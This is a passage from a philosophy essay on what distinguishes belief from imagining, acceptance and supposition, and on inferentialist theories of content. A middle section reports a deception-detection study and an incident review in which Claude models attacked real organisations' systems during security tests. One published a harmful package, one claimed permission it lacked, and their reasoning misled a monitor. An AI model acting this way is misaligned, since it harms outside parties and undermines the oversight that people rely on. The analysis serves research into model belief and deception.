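O'Brien replies that imagining alone never makes the child act. A child can daydream about being an elephant and sit still. To play, she must also want to act the daydream out, and she needs beliefs about the real room, such as that she has an arm and that a chair is within reach. Someone who really came to believe she was an elephant would behave quite differently. O'Brien expects that she herself would try to resign from her job and buy a new bed. On her diagnosis, the argument conflates two meanings of "behaving as if *p*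 were true": behaving as one does when one takes *p* to be actually true, and behaving merely as if it were.

Van Leeuwen, in *The Motivational Role of Belief*, concedes more to Velleman. He thinks imaginings can directly guide choices, but only while a person believes she is playing. As a schoolboy, he was fighting imaginary monsters in a muddy field when his friend Chris called out that he was stuck. Van Leeuwen told him to use his magic powers. Chris answered that he was really stuck, and Van Leeuwen forgot the monsters and went to free Chris's boot. Van Leeuwen's beliefs about the mud could guide him at any point that afternoon, while his imaginings could guide him only during the game, and he relied on his beliefs to tell whether the game was on. He calls belief the "practical ground" of imagining, and he extends the claim to supposition and acceptance.

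Van Leeuwen also gives a regress argument. To act on an imagining, a person must represent that she is in a game. If that representation also worked only in certain settings, she would need another one to tell her that she was in those settings, and so on without end. So some representation must guide action in every setting, and he identifies it as a belief. The regress shows that something has to work in every setting, but not that it has the other features people expect of a belief, such as responding to evidence.

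Philosophers still disagree about whether imagining motivates action in its own right. *Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social and collective) action* (2026) argues that every recent account on which it does still faces the objection that beliefs supply part of the motivation. But O'Brien and Van Leeuwen would both expect the drill driver's real belief to show once something outside the drill matters to her, as when her son phones.

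### Belief and acceptance

Velleman used "acceptance" for every way of regarding something as true, including belief. L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman used it more narrowly, for something a person can do without believing. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), Cohen took belief to be a disposition to feel that something is true when one considers it. Accepting something means adopting a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think. A defence lawyer can choose to accept that her client is innocent even if she can't help feeling sure that he is guilty. On Cohen's definitions, a system that felt nothing could still accept many claims without believing any of them.

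Bratman (1992) argued in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that what it is reasonable to accept can change with the context even when one's beliefs don't. Van Leeuwen illustrates this with a builder who suspects that materials will be cheap this year but assumes high prices in his budget, because running out of money would be worse than having some left over. When he chats with a friend, he doesn't talk or act on that assumption. People also accept things to keep a plan simple or to cooperate with others. According to Bratman, beliefs form the default background to planning in every context, and acceptance adjusts that background for a particular context.

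He distinguished acceptance from mere supposition and pretence. The builder sets aside real money for expensive timber, so he isn't playing a game. The drill driver is more like the builder than like the child, because she doesn't have to imagine any floodwater.

If reasoning and acting from a premise aren't enough for belief, something else must distinguish belief from supposition, pretence and acceptance. Glüer and Wikforss recommend looking at belief's full functional role, including its part in theoretical reasoning.

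### Response to evidence

The driver who saw the sign will stop believing the bridge is closed if a bus comes over it. The bus makes no difference to the drill driver's premise, since she knew all along that the bridge was open. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, make this difference part of the concept of belief. They claim that to think of an attitude as a belief is partly to think of it as regulated for truth.

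However, truth can also regulate attitudes other than belief. *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* describes a counterexample by Rosen in which a history teacher tells a pupil to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. The pupil is still imagining the battle, even though he corrects the scene whenever he gets new evidence.

Some beliefs, though, hardly seem to respond to evidence. Grace Helton, in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* (2018), argued that the believer must at least be able to revise them. People are rationally obliged to revise their beliefs when they meet relevant counter-evidence, and nobody is obliged to do what they can't do. So if someone can't revise a state, given their psychological mechanisms and skills, it isn't a belief. Stubborn people can still have beliefs on this view, because they may be able to revise them even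 if they don't. A harder case is a man with a fixed delusion that an impostor has replaced his wife. No evidence changes his mind, yet he locks the bedroom door against her and calls the police. If he really can't revise the delusion, Helton has to say that he doesn't believe it, and so she can't give the most natural explanation of his actions, which is that he believes his wife is an impostor.

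### Stability across purposes

The drill driver's premise lapses when the drill ends, whereas a belief normally stays with a person whatever she is doing. Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder made this persistence central in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (2014). On their account, believing something means being automatically disposed to treat it as true in reasoning, though special circumstances can override the disposition. People don't have time to weigh every possibility, so they need to take most things for granted.

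Suppose that the driver who saw the sign is 95 per cent sure that the bridge is closed. As before, the bridge would take her 20 minutes if open and 80 if closed, and the tunnel takes 40. The full calculation gives the bridge an average of 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 80 = 77 minutes. If she simply treats the bridge as closed, she compares 80 minutes with 40 and reaches the same decision with less work. Someone then offers her a bet that wins her £1 if the bridge is closed and loses her £1,000 if it is open. If she treated the bridge as closed, she would accept. But the bet is worth 0.95 × £1 − 0.05 × £1,000 = −£49.05, so she should refuse. For Ross and Schroeder, she can refuse the bet and still believe that the bridge is closed. The stakes have overridden her default of treating it as closed, but she will still take the tunnel.

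This also separates her from the builder, who adopts his premise for the budget and then drops it. But a thought can persistently influence someone without being a belief. Van Leeuwen interviewed a woman with severe obsessive compulsive disorder who had felt that she must say prayers in sequences of five to protect her family from things like car accidents. She acted on this thought, although she said she knew the accidents wouldn't happen. Van Leeuwen thinks such thoughts play more of belief's role than imaginings usually do, but not all of it. And as Stalnaker's crossword solver showed, someone can have a belief that they can use for one task but not for another.

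### Availability as a premise

When the driver looks at the barrier, her visual system works out its distance partly from slight differences between the images in her two eyes. Some state in her registers those differences and helps to produce a belief about the distance. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stephen Stich argued that states like this are not beliefs, because people have no conscious access to them and they play little part in the person's other inferences. Stich also applied this to grammar. Suppose a linguist's brain stores a certain rule and uses it whenever she understands a sentence. She also believes that if English has that rule, her colleague's theory is wrong. Storing the rule doesn't lead her to conclude that the theory is wrong, but reading in a book that English has the rule would do so at once.

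In "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), Gareth Evans compared a man who believes that a food is poisonous with a rat that avoids the food because it once fell ill. The rat just avoids the food, while the man may throw it away, warn a friend or serve it to an enemy, depending on what else he believes and wants. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans proposed a further condition, the generality constraint. Someone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for any property *G* she has a conception of, and that *b* is *F*, for anything else *b* she can think about. For example, a driver who can think that the bridge is closed and that the tunnel is long must be able to think that the tunnel is closed. Jerry Fodor similarly claimed that thought is systematic. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he used this claim as evidence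 that the mind's representations have parts that can recombine, and maps, like sentences, would have such parts.

Stich's and Evans's conditions exclude the grammar rule and the rat's aversion, but they don't exclude the driver's supposition in the drill. She can suppose that the tunnel is closed as easily as that the bridge is. She can also draw many conclusions from her premise, such as that the hospital across the river will run short of blood and that the school bus will be late, but she won't phone the school. Someone with a genuine belief, on the other hand, can fail to draw an obvious conclusion from it. The driver who saw the sign may know that her brother walks home over the bridge every evening and not think to warn him.

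So a state can have any one of these features without being a belief, and a belief can temporarily lack any one of them. A state with all of them would be hard to call anything but a belief. When a state has only some, it is more informative to say which ones than to say whether it is a belief.

### Role-play and deception in language models

Language models do well on breadth. If a user says that a bridge is closed, a model can work out how this affects buses, bakeries and ambulances. But it can do the same for an imaginary bridge in a story, so breadth tells us little about whether it believes a premise. Stability is more informative, but it is less clear that models have it. Goldstein and Levinstein regard it as an open question whether models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of a goal.

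Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) met this problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* when they looked for clear examples of models deceiving people. They define strategic deception as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in someone in order to accomplish something. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may only have learned that whining opens the door. To tell whether a model is strategically deceiving someone or has only learned that a behaviour gets a result, an observer has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

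Smith and colleagues discuss an example from MASK, a test of honesty. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified material under the White House and has an incident to hide. When the President asks whether the documents are secure, Gemini 2.5 Pro assures him that they are. It also describes its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK's scoring would count the answer as dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in that situation. When they asked it who would probably write prompts like these, it very often answered "AI safety researcher". When they told it to stop role-playing, it almost always described itself as Gemini again.

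They also told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, in a setting intended to produce lies about its identity. This time they found it very hard to make the model drop the claim without convincing counter-evidence or prompts that resembled attempts to break its safeguards. Obedience to instructions doesn't seem to explain this, because telling the model to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, and neither did giving it a much less plausible character. They conclude that the prompt appeared to change what the model believed about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

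This is reasonable, but all the evidence comes from the model's answers to questions. As Smith and colleagues point out, questioning is least reliable when a model is keeping up a lie, which is the case that matters most. If Gemini really believed it was Qwen, the belief should also affect its actions, such as whose documentation it opens when a user asks it to look up its own limits.

Smith and colleagues think beliefs are often harder to attribute to models than to animals. One reason is that a description of a situation can give a model evidence or invite it to pretend, and an observer may not be able to tell which has happened. An animal usually wants food, safety or a mate, but observers know much less about what a model wants, so its actions reveal less about what it believes. In a chat, almost everything a model does is writing, so there is little other behaviour to compare with its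 words. Training a false claim into a model doesn't avoid the problem, since someone still has to check whether the model believes it. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents, because their actions can contradict what they assert.

### Models that took the internet for a simulation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. The test developers had told the models that they were in a simulated exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left them with access. Anthropic had described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and thought then that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September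 the company regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs solely on the basis of what Claude said.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. In its written reasoning, it called its surroundings a simulation again and again. There are at least three ways to understand this:

- It believed that it was in a simulation. In that case, strong enough evidence to the contrary should have changed its actions as well as its words.
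- It accepted the premise for the sake of the task, as the builder accepts high prices. Then it should have given a different answer when the question served some other purpose.
- It ignored the question. Then learning that the targets were real should have made no difference to what it did.

Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time. These instances judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1 per cent as coming from real systems. It had attributed 72 per cent to the simulation and hadn't addressed the question for the rest. So the model could recognise the evidence but mostly didn't do so in context. This doesn't rule out belief, because people also explain away evidence against things they sincerely believe. But it doesn't establish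 belief either, because the drill driver disregards the traffic on the bridge without believing the drill's premise.

The model's answers to questions were unstable. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88 per cent of answers that they might. The figure later fell almost to zero, then jumped to about 40 per cent after the earlier text was shortened to save space. The model also admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of answers, rather than 13, when the question described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read. Anthropic doesn't consider this a large effect, but who reads an answer has no bearing on whether the internet is real, so the difference is some evidence against sincere belief.

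A more direct test was to change the evidence and let the model continue. When the model saw signs of a real system just before committing to its plan, the share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. The share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. The model may have ignored the question of whether the target was real, but degrees of belief could also explain the result. If its confidence in the simulation fell from 99 to 90 per cent, and it would have stopped only below 50 per cent, it would have had a reason to mention the possibility but no reason to change course.

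When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead by the original route, although in 22 per cent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So whether the target was real affected the model's choice, at least when the answer was unmistakable. But the line came just before the decision, and its position may explain the effect. In another experiment, a reminder that only certain systems were in scope stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it was the last thing in the text, but only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. Moving the line about the live host back three turns would test whether its effect fades in the same way. If it does, the model was probably reacting to a recent sentence rather than relying on a belief.

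An unreleased research model is a better candidate for belief. After its assigned target shut down, it wrote roughly 50,000 tokens about whether the internet it could reach was real, ran tests, and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It read the evidence selectively, as Mythos 5 had. But it backed off every time Anthropic started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when the statement was that the internet was simulated. This isn't conclusive, because words placed in a model's reasoning may steer what it writes next whether or not it believes them. The model also behaved as if it would rather not touch real systems. When it was allowed to end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was down.

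Claude Opus 4.7 relied on the premise that it had permission, not on the simulation. It wrote that its target was a real company, and further evidence of this hardly affected how often it engaged with the company's site. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate from about 69 to 23 per cent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. In 75 per cent of answers, the model said it had permission, but when Anthropic asked who had given it, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. It seems more likely to have taken its permission for granted than to have inferred it from evidence.

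Anthropic notes that many training environments are simulations, so models may tend to conclude that they are in one whenever they are unsure. If Mythos 5 did this, it had the kind of automatic premise that Ross and Schroeder count as belief. The case for belief is weaker by Bratman's standard, because the model's answers varied with the audience. Decisions outside the task would provide better evidence. For example, someone could interrupt the model and ask which outside organisations, if any, needed a warning, making clear that the answer would not affect whether it could continue. A model that believed it was in a simulation should answer that none did, while one that had only accepted the premise to get on with the task should be able to name some.

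Whether Mythos 5 deceived anyone depends partly on whether it believed what it wrote about a simulation. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitoring systems on the transcript, the system flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, but about 50 per cent once the model's reasoning was removed, so the talk of a simulation did mislead a monitor. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence. If the model believed what it wrote, it was wrong but not lying. Even if it didn't, its false statements would be strategic deception in Smith and colleagues' sense only if it wrote them in order to mislead someone, and nothing in the incident establishes that it did.

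## Content as a role in inference

The driver who saw the sign believes that the bridge is closed, and the driver in the flood drill only accepts it. Their attitudes differ but have the same content. Inferentialists explain this shared content by its role in reasoning, which consists of what it follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out. Either driver can conclude that an ambulance will have to go another way, and either would have to give up her premise before assuming that the bridge is open. On this view, a state has propositional content because it can serve as a premise and as a conclusion. The view is only about content, so it doesn't need to explain how believing differs from accepting.

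### Into language, within it and out again

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars developed the view in the 1950s by comparing language to a game with rules. The driver enters the game when she sees a barrier and thinks "The bridge is closed". She makes a move within it when she concludes "I shall take the tunnel", where "shall" expresses an intention and not a prediction. She leaves the game when she turns the wheel. Only the move within the game is an inference, since neither the barrier nor the turn of the wheel is a sentence that could serve as a premise or conclusion. Murzi and Steinberger explain in *Inferentialism* (2015) that to cover all of language, and not just words like "and", the theory has to include perception and action, because otherwise nothing would connect the game to the world.

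*Roles and Reasons* (Brandom 2025) starts from a remark by Sellars, who credited Kant with the insight that judgments are by nature things that can occur in reasoning. The driver's thought gets its content partly from its usefulness as a premise, rather than first getting a content, say by resembling a closed bridge, and then turning out to be useful. Dretske and Fodor held instead that a state's content comes from a lawlike link between the state and something in the world. Murzi and Steinberger note that, on this approach, a creature could in principle have only one concept. For an inferentialist that is impossible, because a concept with no inferential connections to other concepts would have no content.

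Most of the inferences that matter here aren't formally valid. For example, anyone who understands the words can infer "Philadelphia is east of Pittsburgh" from "Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia". We could make this inference formally valid by adding the premise that if one city is west of another, the second is east of the first. Sellars thought this premise was unnecessary, as Brandom (1998) explains in *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*. The inference is already good because of what "west" and "east" mean. Sellars called such inferences material.

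Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never made clear what these moves and transitions are. Gilbert Harman and Ned Block took them to be processes in a thinker's psychology, while Robert Brandom took them to be changes in what a speaker is responsible for.

### Roles in a thinker's psychology

In *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, Harman argues that words get their meaning from the thoughts they express, thoughts get their content from the concepts in them, and concepts get their content from their functional role. That role includes what a concept does in perception, inference and practical reasoning. It also includes its relations to things outside the thinker, which is why he calls the theory nonsolipsistic.

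Harman distinguishes using symbols to communicate from using them to calculate. Someone adding a column of figures isn't telling anybody anything, not even herself. Harman takes calculation to be the basic use, so on his view a thinker who never spoke to anyone could still have thoughts with content.

He can state the role of logical concepts almost exactly. A concept means "and" if any two thoughts immediately imply the compound it forms from them, and that compound immediately implies each of the two. The role of colour concepts depends more on perception, but it also involves inference. For example, something red at a certain place and time isn't also green there and then, and green is a sign of unripeness in some fruits.

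Harman thinks a belief can have a definite content without having a regular role of its own. Probably nobody reading this has ever believed that they once bathed in Coca-Cola, and such a belief would have no regular role in anyone's thinking. Its content would still be definite, because the concepts of bathing and of Coca-Cola have regular roles in other thoughts. So the claim that contents are possible premises and conclusions doesn't imply that someone has reasoned with each of them.

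Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, separates a weak form of the theory from a strong one. In the weak form, a state has content at all because it plays a role in a thinker's psychology. In the strong form, its role also determines which content it has. This role includes what a thought does and what it would do in other circumstances, but not effects unrelated to meaning. For example, if happy thoughts strengthen the immune system, that effect isn't part of their content.

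Block's main argument for the strong form is that many terms can only be defined together. Nobody can define "force", "mass" or "momentum" without using other terms from the same group, and students learn them by solving problems with them. Similarly, a modern chemist who wants to understand the theory of phlogiston has to learn to use the word "principle" roughly as eighteenth-century chemists did. Physics and chemistry are favourable cases, though, because their terms belong to explicit theories. It's less obvious that anyone learns everyday words like "dog" this way.

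People sometimes mistake coyotes for dogs, so the actual role of their concept "dog" includes calling some coyotes dogs. If its whole role fixed its content, the concept would apply to those coyotes and there would be no mistake. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised the problem for arithmetic. One person says by mistake that 57 + 65 = 5. Another says it correctly, because by "+" he means a function that matches addition everywhere except here, where it gives 5. The problem is to explain what makes it true that the first person meant addition.

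One reply is that she would correct herself if someone pointed out the error. But critics doubt that two people who mean different functions must also differ in how they are disposed to correct themselves. Others propose an idealised role that leaves out errors, as the laws of free fall leave out friction. But physicists can say what friction is without mentioning free fall, whereas it is hard to say which inferences are errors without first knowing what the words mean.

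### The parrot that says "red"

For Brandom, the correct inferences give a claim its content, whether or not a given speaker tends to make them, and he doesn't try to derive them from a thinker's habits. Murzi and Steinberger call this the normative version of inferentialism, in contrast to descriptive versions based on the inferences people actually make.

Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. It might be as reliable as any person. But many things respond reliably to their surroundings, such as iron, which rusts in some and not in others. In Brandom's terms, the parrot labels things as red but doesn't describe them as red, because it doesn't know that a red thing is coloured or that it can't be green all over.

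A person can be in the same position. Suppose someone gives you a wand with a light that comes on when you point it at anything "grivey". You find that cats, doorknobs and loudspeakers are grivey but dogs and microphones aren't. You could apply the word without mistakes and still have no idea what you had learned about a cat by finding that it was grivey.

Suppose you are clearing out an attic where the owner has put coloured stickers on the boxes. At first you learn only that the boxes with red stickers have something in common. Then you find out that red means throw away, green means keep and yellow means look inside and decide. The stickers now describe the boxes because something follows from them, in this case a practical conclusion about what to do with each box.

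Brandom follows Michael Dummett in holding that a claim's content depends on both when it is appropriate to make the claim and what follows from it. The same circumstances can justify saying either "I will write a book about Hegel" or "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel", but only the first implies that the speaker won't be struck dead by lightning in the next few minutes. A theory based only on the grounds for a claim would treat the two as equivalent.

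Brandom also distinguishes between what a claim implies and what the act of making it implies. If John reports that the traffic light is red, we can infer that cars should stop from what he said, and that he can see the light from the fact that he said it. The parrot's squawk, like a photocell's reading, supports only the second kind of inference. We can infer that something red is probably nearby because the squawk occurred.

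The same content can also occur in a sentence without the speaker claiming it. Someone who says "If the bridge is closed, we'll be late" hasn't claimed that the bridge is closed. This is why the drill driver can reason with the content of the other driver's belief without sharing the belief.

Brandom thinks that making a claim means taking on a commitment. When the driver tells her passenger that the bridge is closed, she becomes answerable for it. He can ask what entitles her to say so, and she can mention the sign. She also commits herself to whatever follows, and she can't be entitled to an incompatible claim, such as that buses are crossing the bridge as usual. People keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements, and the significance of a remark is how it changes the score. (Philosophers disagree about whether a language model could answer for its claims in this way.)

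On a psychological account, the driver who doesn't think to warn her brother that his way home is closed has failed to draw a conclusion. That failure is a gap in her belief's role, and we have to decide whether it matters. On Brandom's account, she is committed to the conclusion whether or not she thinks of it. His account also makes it easy to say that someone who calls a coyote a dog is wrong.

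But something has to make an inference correct. Brandom argues that norms are implicit in how people treat one another's claims, for instance by challenging some and accepting others. A whole community can be wrong about a coyote too, so he can't reduce these norms to what the community tends to accept. His theory makes better sense of mistakes than a purely descriptive one, but it begins with a notion of responsibility that psychologists would want explained.

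### Opening an umbrella

In his 1998 paper, Brandom extends the account to practical reasoning with three examples. Each goes from a belief straight to an intention.

| Inference | What would state the norm behind it | Who has the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only opening my umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open it. | "I want to stay dry." | Anyone with that preference |
| I work at a bank and am leaving for the office, so I shall put on a necktie. | "Bank employees must wear neckties." | Any employee of the bank, whatever they want |
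| Passing on this gossip would hurt someone for nothing, so I shall keep it to myself. | "It is wrong to hurt people for nothing." | Everyone |

On Donald Davidson's approach, these inferences are incomplete. A full reason for action consists of a belief and a favourable attitude, such as a desire, so the umbrella inference is missing the premise "I want to stay dry". The natural argument for this is that the inference fails if the person doesn't want to stay dry.

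According to Brandom, what we really know is that the inference fails if the person wants the opposite. His example, too, is someone who likes singing in the rain. Adding "I want to get wet" to the premises does spoil the inference, but this would show that a desire to stay dry had been a premise all along only if good inferences stayed good whatever one added to them. Mathematical proofs are like that. Ordinary reasoning isn't, as Brandom shows with a match:

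- If I strike this dry, well-made match, it will light.
- If I strike it in a very strong electromagnetic field, it won't.
- If it is in such a field but inside a Faraday cage, which shields it, it will.
- If, in addition, someone has pumped the oxygen out of the room, it won't.

It would be strange to say that anyone who expects a match to light relies on a premise about pumps. We also can't list every possible exception, because we can't know in advance what they all are. Brandom thinks the phrase "other things being equal" doesn't help, because it signals that there are exceptions without identifying them.

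Brandom thinks "I want to stay dry" isn't a premise but puts into words a pattern of inference that the speaker already endorses. Someone who accepts the umbrella inference will also accept "Only standing under the awning will keep me dry, so I shall stand there" and "Only staying in the car will keep me dry, so I shall stay there". Having the preference consists in accepting this whole family of inferences. "Ought" and "must" put other patterns of inference into words. This fits Alvarez's view that such desires aren't usually premises.

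The argument from exceptions seems right, but it doesn't cover someone who doesn't care either way. A man who is indifferent to getting wet has no contrary desire, yet "only my umbrella will keep me dry" gives him no reason to open it. Brandom can coherently reply that the inference isn't good for this man because he doesn't endorse the pattern. But then whether the inference is good still depends on something about the person besides his beliefs, whether we call it a premise or a licence to infer. Brandom allows that we can treat the inference as having a missing premise, and denies only that we must.

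An observer trying to work out Angus's beliefs from his trip therefore faces much the same problem. She has to know which patterns of inference he endorses, rather than what he desires.

Brandom's account is relevant to whether a role in practical reasoning could give a state its content. He holds that philosophers can explain the role of beliefs in theoretical reasoning without mentioning action, but can't explain belief by starting with action. One reason is that practical reasoning needs beliefs as premises. Another is that intentions need content too. To intend to put a ball through a hoop, a person has to grasp what would have to be true for her to succeed.

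The purely practical consequences of the attic stickers need not count against this order, because the person clearing the attic already knows a great deal about boxes, owners and rubbish. By contrast, Evans's rat, which avoids the food that made it ill, has a state that does little more than guide its actions. Brandom would deny that this state has propositional content. Stalnaker begins with action, so he can more easily count the rat as a simple believer.

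Brandom models the step from intention to action on perception. Just as the driver reliably responds to a barrier by taking on the commitment that the bridge is closed, she reliably responds to "I shall take the tunnel" by turning the wheel. Brandom explains weakness of will as a failure of this link. Someone who thinks "I should take the tunnel" but drives on towards the bridge has attributed a commitment to herself, as an onlooker might, but the commitment doesn't have the effect that "I shall" normally has.

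### A mathematical version

Ulf Hlobil and Brandom gave the theory a mathematical form in *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024). Horty (2026), in a review of the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, notes that most formal work on inferentialism is about proofs, whereas Brandom's version centres on empirical language. In empirical language, new information can defeat a good inference. Horty credits Hlobil and Brandom with significantly advancing the programme and suggesting ways to connect it to current research on such defeasible reasoning.

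The handout for Brandom's *Roles and Reasons* lecture sets out the main definitions:

- A *vocabulary* is a set of sentences together with a specification of which implications among them are good.
- A *candidate implication* is any pair ⟨*X*, *Y*⟩, good or bad, where *X* is a set of premises and *Y* a set of conclusions. The premises hold together, while the conclusions are alternatives. If ⟨*X*, ∅⟩ is good, where ∅ is the empty set, the premises in *X* are incompatible.
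- The *range of subjunctive robustness* of ⟨*X*, *Y*⟩ is the set of additions that would keep it good, or make it good if it isn't. It contains every pair ⟨*W*, *Z*⟩ for which ⟨*X* ∪ *W*, *Y* ∪ *Z*⟩ is good, where ∪ combines two sets.
- The *content* of a sentence is a pair of roles. Its premissory role depends on what it implies, alone or with other premises, and its conclusory role on what implies it.

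Here is a vocabulary with just three sentences:

- *B*: The bridge is closed.
- *F*: The ferry is running.
- *H*: The drive takes an hour.

Three sentences form eight sets, counting the empty one, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 candidate implications. In 37 of them, some sentence is both a premise and a conclusion, and we count these as good. We add two that depend on the local roads. *B* implies *H*, because the way round is slow. *B* also implies that either *F* or *H* is true. But *B* and *F* together don't imply *H*, because the ferry is quicker. None of the remaining candidates is good either.

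The range of subjunctive robustness of "*B*, so *H*" contains 60 of the 64 possible additions. The other four add nothing new except the premise that the ferry is running. In a richer vocabulary, the range would also show that the inference still holds if we learn that it is Tuesday, and that, after we learn that the ferry is running, it holds again if we also learn that the ferry doesn't take cars.

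Brandom gives the example of a hungry lion near a gazelle. The lion's hunger is a reason to expect it to chase the gazelle, but not if an elephant has just crushed the gazelle. A beetle on a distant branch makes no difference to this inference. Brandom thinks that someone with no sense at all of which facts would matter here wouldn't have the concept of a lion.

To find the premissory role of *B*, we start with ⟨{*B*}, ∅⟩ and ask which additions would produce a good implication. Adding *H* as a conclusion does, but not if we also add *F* as a premise. For the conclusory role, we start with ⟨∅, {*B*}⟩ and ask what would support *B*. In this vocabulary, only *B* itself does. If we added a fourth sentence, "A sign by the road reads 'Bridge closed'", and counted the inference from it to *B* as good, that sentence would become part of *B*'s conclusory role.

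Strictly speaking, a role is the class of all implications with the same range. Two sentences therefore have the same content exactly when replacing one with the other, as a premise or as a conclusion, never changes whether an implication is good. Negation swaps a sentence's roles as premise and conclusion, so "The bridge isn't closed" works as a premise the way *B* works as a conclusion.

Good inferences don't always form chains. *B* implies *H*. In classical logic, *H* implies "If the ferry is running, the drive takes an hour", because a conditional is true whenever its second half is. If we could chain these two inferences, *B* would imply the conditional. But on this account, premises imply "if *F*, then *H*" exactly when adding *F* to them gives *H*. Adding *F* to *B* doesn't give *H*, so *B* doesn't imply the conditional. *First-Order Implication-Space Semantics* (Hlobil 2026) sets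 out the general argument.

The account also distinguishes contents that are true in exactly the same possible worlds, such as *B* and the longer claim "The bridge is closed, and the ferry either is or isn't running". Hlobil requires anything that follows from an "or" claim to follow from each half. In his example, someone infers that the post office is open from the premise that it is Tuesday or Wednesday, and we can fairly object that the post office is closed on Wednesdays. By this rule, if the longer claim implied *H*, then *B* and *F* together would imply *H*, which they don't. So the longer claim doesn't imply *H*, although *B* does.

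This avoids the result that all necessary truths have the same content. But it also implies that mentioning that the ferry either is or isn't running can spoil an inference, which is odd because everyone already knows that. One could reply that mentioning the ferry raises a possibility that the original inference assumed wouldn't arise, but that sounds more like a fact about conversation than a difference in what the two sentences say.

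The 2024 version treated simple sentences as wholes, so it couldn't represent reasoning about "everything" or "something". Hlobil's 2026 paper adds such reasoning. This is difficult because a standard rule of logic fails for everyday inferences. The rule lets us replace an instance with a generalisation in the premises. Suppose there are two beer bottles in the fridge and the first is empty. People don't usually keep empty bottles in the fridge, so there is probably still beer. If we learn instead that every bottle in the fridge is empty, that conclusion no longer follows, even though the generalisation implies that the first bottle is empty. Hlobil's system allows for such cases and still recovers all of classical first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some".

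All of this takes the good implications as given. A middle-aged man with chest pain that spreads to his left arm is probably having a heart attack, but not if his tests are normal and the pain gets worse when he breathes in. As Hlobil points out, whether these inferences are good is a medical question that no formal theory can settle. The mathematics shows how contents depend on which implications are good, but not what makes them good, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement between Harman and Brandom.

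### Whether two thinkers can share a belief

Suppose a second driver thinks that the ferry carries only foot passengers. For him, *B* and *F* together do imply *H*. *B* and *F* therefore have different roles as premises for the two drivers, and *H* has a different role as a conclusion. If each driver's own inferences fix the content of their thoughts, the drivers share none of these three contents. When one says that the bridge is closed and the other says that it isn't, they aren't disagreeing. Since any two people differ in some of their inferences, no two people would believe the same thing. This is the objection from holism, which Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed in 1992.

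Many inferentialists reply that only some inferences fix content. Perhaps "cars can't cross" is part of what "the bridge is closed" means, while the length of the drive isn't. They usually count only inferences that are valid purely because of what the words mean. W. V. Quine doubted that there is a principled difference between these and inferences that depend on facts. Block answers that inferences can fix meaning without being valid by meaning alone. For instance, the inferences that fix a word's meaning might be those that explain the rest of a person's use of it, as Paul Horwich proposed. This approach is reasonable, but the convincing examples are mostly logical words, and nobody has listed the inferences that fix the meaning of "bridge".

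Another reply is that people's contents need only be similar, not identical. The two drivers' vocabularies agree on 63 of the 64 candidate implications, which seems close enough for most purposes. But this figure depends on matching her word "ferry" with his, which assumes we already know which of their contents correspond. It also gives every implication the same weight, though a disagreement about whether cars can cross a closed bridge would presumably matter more than one about the ferry.

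A third reply uses the normative version of the theory. If the correct inferences in the drivers' shared language fix content, then both drivers mean the same thing by "ferry" and one of them is wrong about it. This reply is the most useful for attributing beliefs because it lets an observer say that a driver is mistaken.

It makes understanding harder to explain, however. Nobody knows all the correct inferences in a language. Murzi and Steinberger think it incredible that someone's understanding of "measurable cardinal", a term for a kind of infinite number, should depend on whether she would infer from "Puck is a cat" that Puck is an animal. Brandom requires only a rough and fallible ability to tell good inferences from bad ones. He doesn't say how rough it can be, so there will be borderline cases of having a concept.

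### New combinations of concepts

People understand sentences they have never met before, apparently by working out the meaning from the words and their arrangement. So the meaning of a whole should depend only on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together, a requirement called compositionality. Fodor and Lepore argued that inferential roles don't satisfy it. Someone may infer "This is dangerous" from "This is a rattling snake" even if she wouldn't infer it from "This is rattling" or from "This is a snake". The inference seems to depend on the combination rather than on either part alone.

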